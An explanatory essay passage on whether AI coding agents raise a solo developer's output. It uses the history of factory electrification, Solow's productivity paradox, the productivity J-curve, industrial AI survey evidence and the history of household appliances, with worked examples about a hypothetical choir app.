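Newer models can predict results fairly well when a computer scores them. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much each of 269 changes would improve or worsen a machine learning program. Given the existing code, its score and the exact change, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt 82% of the time. Bansal and colleagues calculate that trying only the change it rated highest would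 achieve, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best change. The choir developer has no automatic score for how useful singers find the app.

Some researchers have tried using AI to simulate users. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, who work at Spotify, show in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) that simulated answers can give the right result if researchers first calibrate them against real people's answers and certain other conditions hold. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) treats simulated users as a way to get more out of a real test, and warns of fundamental problems with replacing people completely. Both approaches need data from real users, which someone starting a first app doesn't have.

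AI advice can also make a developer too confident. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research on new businesses, warns founders against launching an unready product just because AI has made it look polished. A choir app with a smooth design and a well-written description may look ready before any singer has used it.

*Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, comes closer to measuring whether AI improves what people build. Researchers told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed only 12% more tasks but earned 1.9 times as much revenue, which suggests that they also chose more valuable work. But the largest revenue gains were among the most successful firms, so a typical firm may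 have gained much less. The experiment also did not separate the effect of AI's advice on what to build from the effects of its other uses.

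## Earlier technologies whose gains came late

The benefits of reorganising work around a new technology can take decades to arrive. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, after many owners had redesigned their factories around the motors. If AI coding assistants follow the same pattern, developers may be building less than expected because they have not yet changed how they work, and the gains will come later.

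### Electric motors in unchanged factories

The economic historian Paul David made this comparison in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's point that 1900 was about as long after Edison's light bulb as 1990 was after the first memory chips and microprocessors. In 1900, electric motors still drove less than 5% of factory machinery.

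*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

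At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. From the 1890s, many factories switched to "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. One department could then work late while the others were shut down. Group drive typically used 20–25% less coal, but fuel for power was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

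The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. But owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

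These gains took decades to show up across manufacturing. The table combines Devine's figures with a 1919 figure from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Year | Share of machine power from electric motors | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 12% |
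| 1929 | About 78% | 72% |

By 1919 electric motors supplied half the power in factories, yet output per hour was growing no faster than before. Many of those motors still turned shafts. Owners had little reason to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design factories built for electric motors. Electricity from power companies also became much cheaper only after about 1914–1917.

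Electricity was only one cause of the surge. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War. In the 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor better. In 1990 David linked about half of the acceleration in the 1920s to the spread of motors that drove individual machines. The history supports the idea that reorganizing work matters, but it does not show that a surge always follows.

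### Solow's paradox

David wrote about electricity because economists were puzzled by computers. In July 1987 Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Offices seemed to have gained least. *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* (Attewell, 1994) cites Stephen Roach's finding that office workers in service industries were no more productive in 1987 than in the mid-1960s, although those industries received 84% of the country's investment in information technology.

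*The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) sorted the proposed explanations for the paradox into four groups. Each has a counterpart for someone building the choir app.

| Explanation | Computers | The choir app |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Statistics miss better service and wider choice | A count of releases misses an easier way to find a recording |
| Delay | Firms need time to learn and adjust | The developer has not yet learned to check an agent's work quickly |
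| Redistribution | One firm gains customers that another loses | The app takes singers from a similar app |
| Mismanagement | Firms buy computers they don't need or use them badly | The developer spends the saved time on colour themes |

If mismeasurement or delay is the explanation, the benefits are real but hidden or still to come. Redistribution and mismanagement are more pessimistic explanations, because the economy as a whole may never gain much if they are right. Redistribution also explains why people would keep buying a technology with no overall benefit. For example, a developer whose rivals all use AI may need it just to keep the same number of users.

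Brynjolfsson also showed that part of the paradox was an illusion, because the country's stock of information technology was too small to raise growth noticeably. It was worth about 10% of a year's national output. If it earned a 20% return, it would have raised output by 2% over the 30 years it took to build up, or less than 0.07 percentage points of growth a year. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) also lists computers' small share of the economy among the common explanations. This explanation does not apply to a developer who uses an agent every evening, since a large effect on that person's output would be easy to see.

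American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. Output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year until about 2004, roughly twice as fast as in the previous two decades, and David's prediction seemed right. But growth then slowed again, and part of the earlier growth had come from the computer industry itself, which was making much faster machines every year. During the boom, David (2000) cautioned in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that such gains are never assured, because firms can spend years on methods that turn out not to work.

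### The productivity J-curve

If learning takes time away from production, output can fall before it rises. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how this distorts productivity statistics. A new general-purpose technology, one that is useful across the economy, requires firms to train people and redesign their work. National accounts record the cost of this effort but mostly omit the knowledge it creates. Measured productivity is therefore too low in the early years and too high later, when that knowledge helps produce goods but isn't counted as an input.

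Suppose the choir developer has 40 hours a month and makes four features, at ten hours each. For three months, the developer spends 12 hours a month writing automated tests, preparing instructions for an agent and finding singers to try early versions. The other 28 hours produce 2.8 features a month at the old speed. From the fourth month, these new methods let the developer make six features a month.

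| Month | Old methods | New methods | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4 a month | 2.8 a month | −3.6 features |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −1.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | +0.4 |
| 6 to 12 | 4 a month | 6 a month | +14.4 |

A researcher would report a 30% fall in output if they stopped counting after three months, but a 30% rise if they counted for a year.

In the model, the early fall in output is an accounting error. The developer could have built 1.2 features in the 12 hours a month spent on preparation, so if the new methods are worth at least that much, true output never dropped below four features a month. The opposite error begins in the fourth month, when the developer appears 50% more productive per hour but part of that gain is a return on the 36 hours of preparation. If the methods turn out to be useless, however, the developer has lost 3.6 features.

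Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied the model to American data and found large effects for software in particular. By the end of 2017, their adjusted level of productivity was 15.9% higher than the official one, a gap that had built up over decades. The effect of AI was still small in 2018 but growing.

### What happened in American factories

The best recent evidence of an AI J-curve comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and combined the answers with records of tens of thousands of businesses. The survey covered AI that predicts, recommends or decides, such as a camera system that learns to spot faulty products.

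Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. A typical increase in AI use (one standard deviation on the researchers' index) was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, after allowing for many other differences between the factories. A second method gave a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to businesses whose adoption depended on whether they had enough AI expertise, and McElheran and colleagues do not think it represents digitally advanced firms that were already prepared. Because the two estimates are so far apart, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

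Factories using AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, which suggests that these losses came from real disruption on the factory floor and not just an accounting error. Older factories did worst, and about half of their productivity loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well, such as structured ways of tracking and fixing problems. A developer could make the same mistake if an agent's speed led them to stop testing each change before starting the next.

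Over time, early adopters grew faster on average. Among younger factories, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. But these results cover only factories that survived. Suppose ten factories adopt AI and each makes 100 units. If two close and the other eight grow to 110, the survivors' output is up 10%, but the group's total falls from 1,000 units to 880. The comparison would be too favorable to AI if adopters closed more often than other factories.

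McElheran and colleagues also did not know what year each factory adopted AI, so they could not tell when the gains overtook the losses. Their performance data end in 2022, years before coding agents. The study is good evidence that AI can disrupt an organisation before it helps, but it is little help in predicting whether developers would have a similar dip, or how long it would last.

So far, developers' records show little sign of an initial dip in output. On GitHub and at Microsoft, people produced more code soon after they adopted agents, and firms in the Jellyfish data finished about as much work as before. METR's two trials look more like a J-curve, since the developers who took part in both were probably faster in late 2025 than they had been early that year. But the tools had also changed, and GitHub records suggest that gains follow new model releases more than practice.

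### Reorganising one person's work

For a developer working alone, the equivalents of the shafts are habits, ways of checking code and ways of reaching users. Most people can keep all of these unchanged when they first get an agent. A developer who asks for one feature, waits for it, reads every line and then tries the whole app by hand is fitting the agent into an old way of working, much as the textile mill used its motor to turn the existing shafts.

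A factory owner had to wait for a building to wear out before replacing it made sense, but some of a developer's reorganising soon saves more time than it takes. Suppose the choir developer accepts six changes an evening and spends ten minutes trying out the app after each one, an hour in all. If automatic tests take eight hours to set up and cut each check to two minutes, the developer saves 48 minutes an evening and recovers the eight hours after ten evenings.

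Reaching users takes longer. Singers may be willing to try a new version only during the concert season, and a developer may need years to become known among choirs. Even if an agent drafts the messages to choirs, the developer still has to wait for the season. If checking improves within weeks and reaching users takes years, the developer could soon have many more working features but wait a long time for more people to use them.

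Existing software is the closest thing a developer has to an old factory. Large, long-running projects like those in METR's first trial are hard to reorganise, whereas a new choir app can have tests and written explanations from the first day. David argued in 1990 that this problem could be worse for computers than for electricity, because buildings eventually wear out and their owners have to rethink them, while an organisation's information and procedures do not wear out. Software doesn't either, so a developer can keep patching an awkward old program indefinitely.

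### Fast adoption and fast change

Electric motors took about 25 years to rise from 0.5% to 38% of the power driving American factory machinery. By David's measure, computers took 18 years to make the same rise as a share of the services of business equipment. Coding assistants have spread much faster, since developers can install one in minutes. According to Dubach's title, 93% of developers already use AI tools.

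That comparison overstates how certain a short delay is. The number of motors was a poor measure of the gains from electricity, because a motor turning an old shaft counted the same as one built into a new production line. Counting developers who have an assistant has the same weakness. Nobody has a good count of how many have changed the way they test, plan or find users.

Rapid improvement in the tools is a better reason to expect a short delay. An agent can help reorganise the work around it, for example by writing tests that make its own output easier to check, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Newer models may also make some reorganising unnecessary. For example, developers may not need to learn how to divide a project into small tasks for an agent if the next model can do it.

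But frequent change also makes it harder to settle into a good routine. David blamed part of the disappointment with personal computers on the steady arrival of new software versions with more features, which users had to keep learning and adjusting to. In the J-curve example, the developer is still 1.6 features behind at the end of the fourth month. If a new agent then makes the developer's written instructions useless, the time spent on them may never be recovered. The automatic tests and the list of willing singers would still be useful with any agent, so time spent on them is less likely to be wasted than time spent on tricks for getting good results from one model.

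### Machines that did not shorten housework

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why American housewives still worked such long hours after they got running water, gas stoves, vacuum cleaners and washing machines. The expected saving in time had not come even after decades. Surveys compiled by the sociologist Joann Vanek had found that full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

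One reason was that standards rose. If a weekly wash takes four hours by hand and one hour with a machine, a family that starts washing four times a week has cleaner clothes but saves no time. The machines also replaced other people's work. Families that had sent their laundry out or paid someone to do it now washed it at home, and that job usually fell to the mother.

Both changes can happen to a developer. Once an agent can make a choir app look professional, the developer may feel that a plain one is no longer good enough, and singers used to polished apps may agree. A developer who would once have asked a friend to draw the icons may now spend an evening generating them. The app gets better but takes as many evenings as before, so the developer finishes no more apps in a year.

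David described something similar in offices. Personal computers led to better-looking documents, reports with charts, and slides for every talk, but did little to change how groups worked together. He noted that preparing to do a task on a computer could fill the time people had once set aside for the task itself.

Waiting does not change this, because people have already taken the gain as higher quality. But the pattern is not permanent. Women's housework fell substantially after the mid-1960s as more of them took paid jobs, which suggests that people relax their standards when their time becomes more valuable. A developer with a new baby may likewise decide that a plain version of the app is good enough.

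### How long a delay can explain the shortfall

Comparisons with electricity and computers are biased because people choose technologies that eventually succeeded and leave out inventions that disappointed their buyers for years and then disappeared. David also warned against the opposite error. People who see a technology's distant future clearly often overlook the obstacles just ahead, and when the gains come late, others wrongly dismiss the technology as hype.

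A delay can also explain any result if nobody says how long it should last, because flat output can always be put down to gains that are still to come. The 40 years between Edison's first power stations and the surge of the 1920s would be far too long to allow for a developer who recovers the time spent writing tests within ten evenings. A few years might be reasonable for finding an audience.

Researchers could test the idea by giving a large group of solo developers the same agent and helping a random half reorganise their work, including setting up automatic tests, planning smaller first versions and finding people to try them. Both groups would switch to new models at the same time, so better tools could not explain a difference between them. If developers are in the dip of a J-curve, those who got help should finish less than the others for a few months and then overtake them. If after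 two or three years they finish no more programs than the others and have no more users, slow adjustment of these kinds is probably not what holds developers back.
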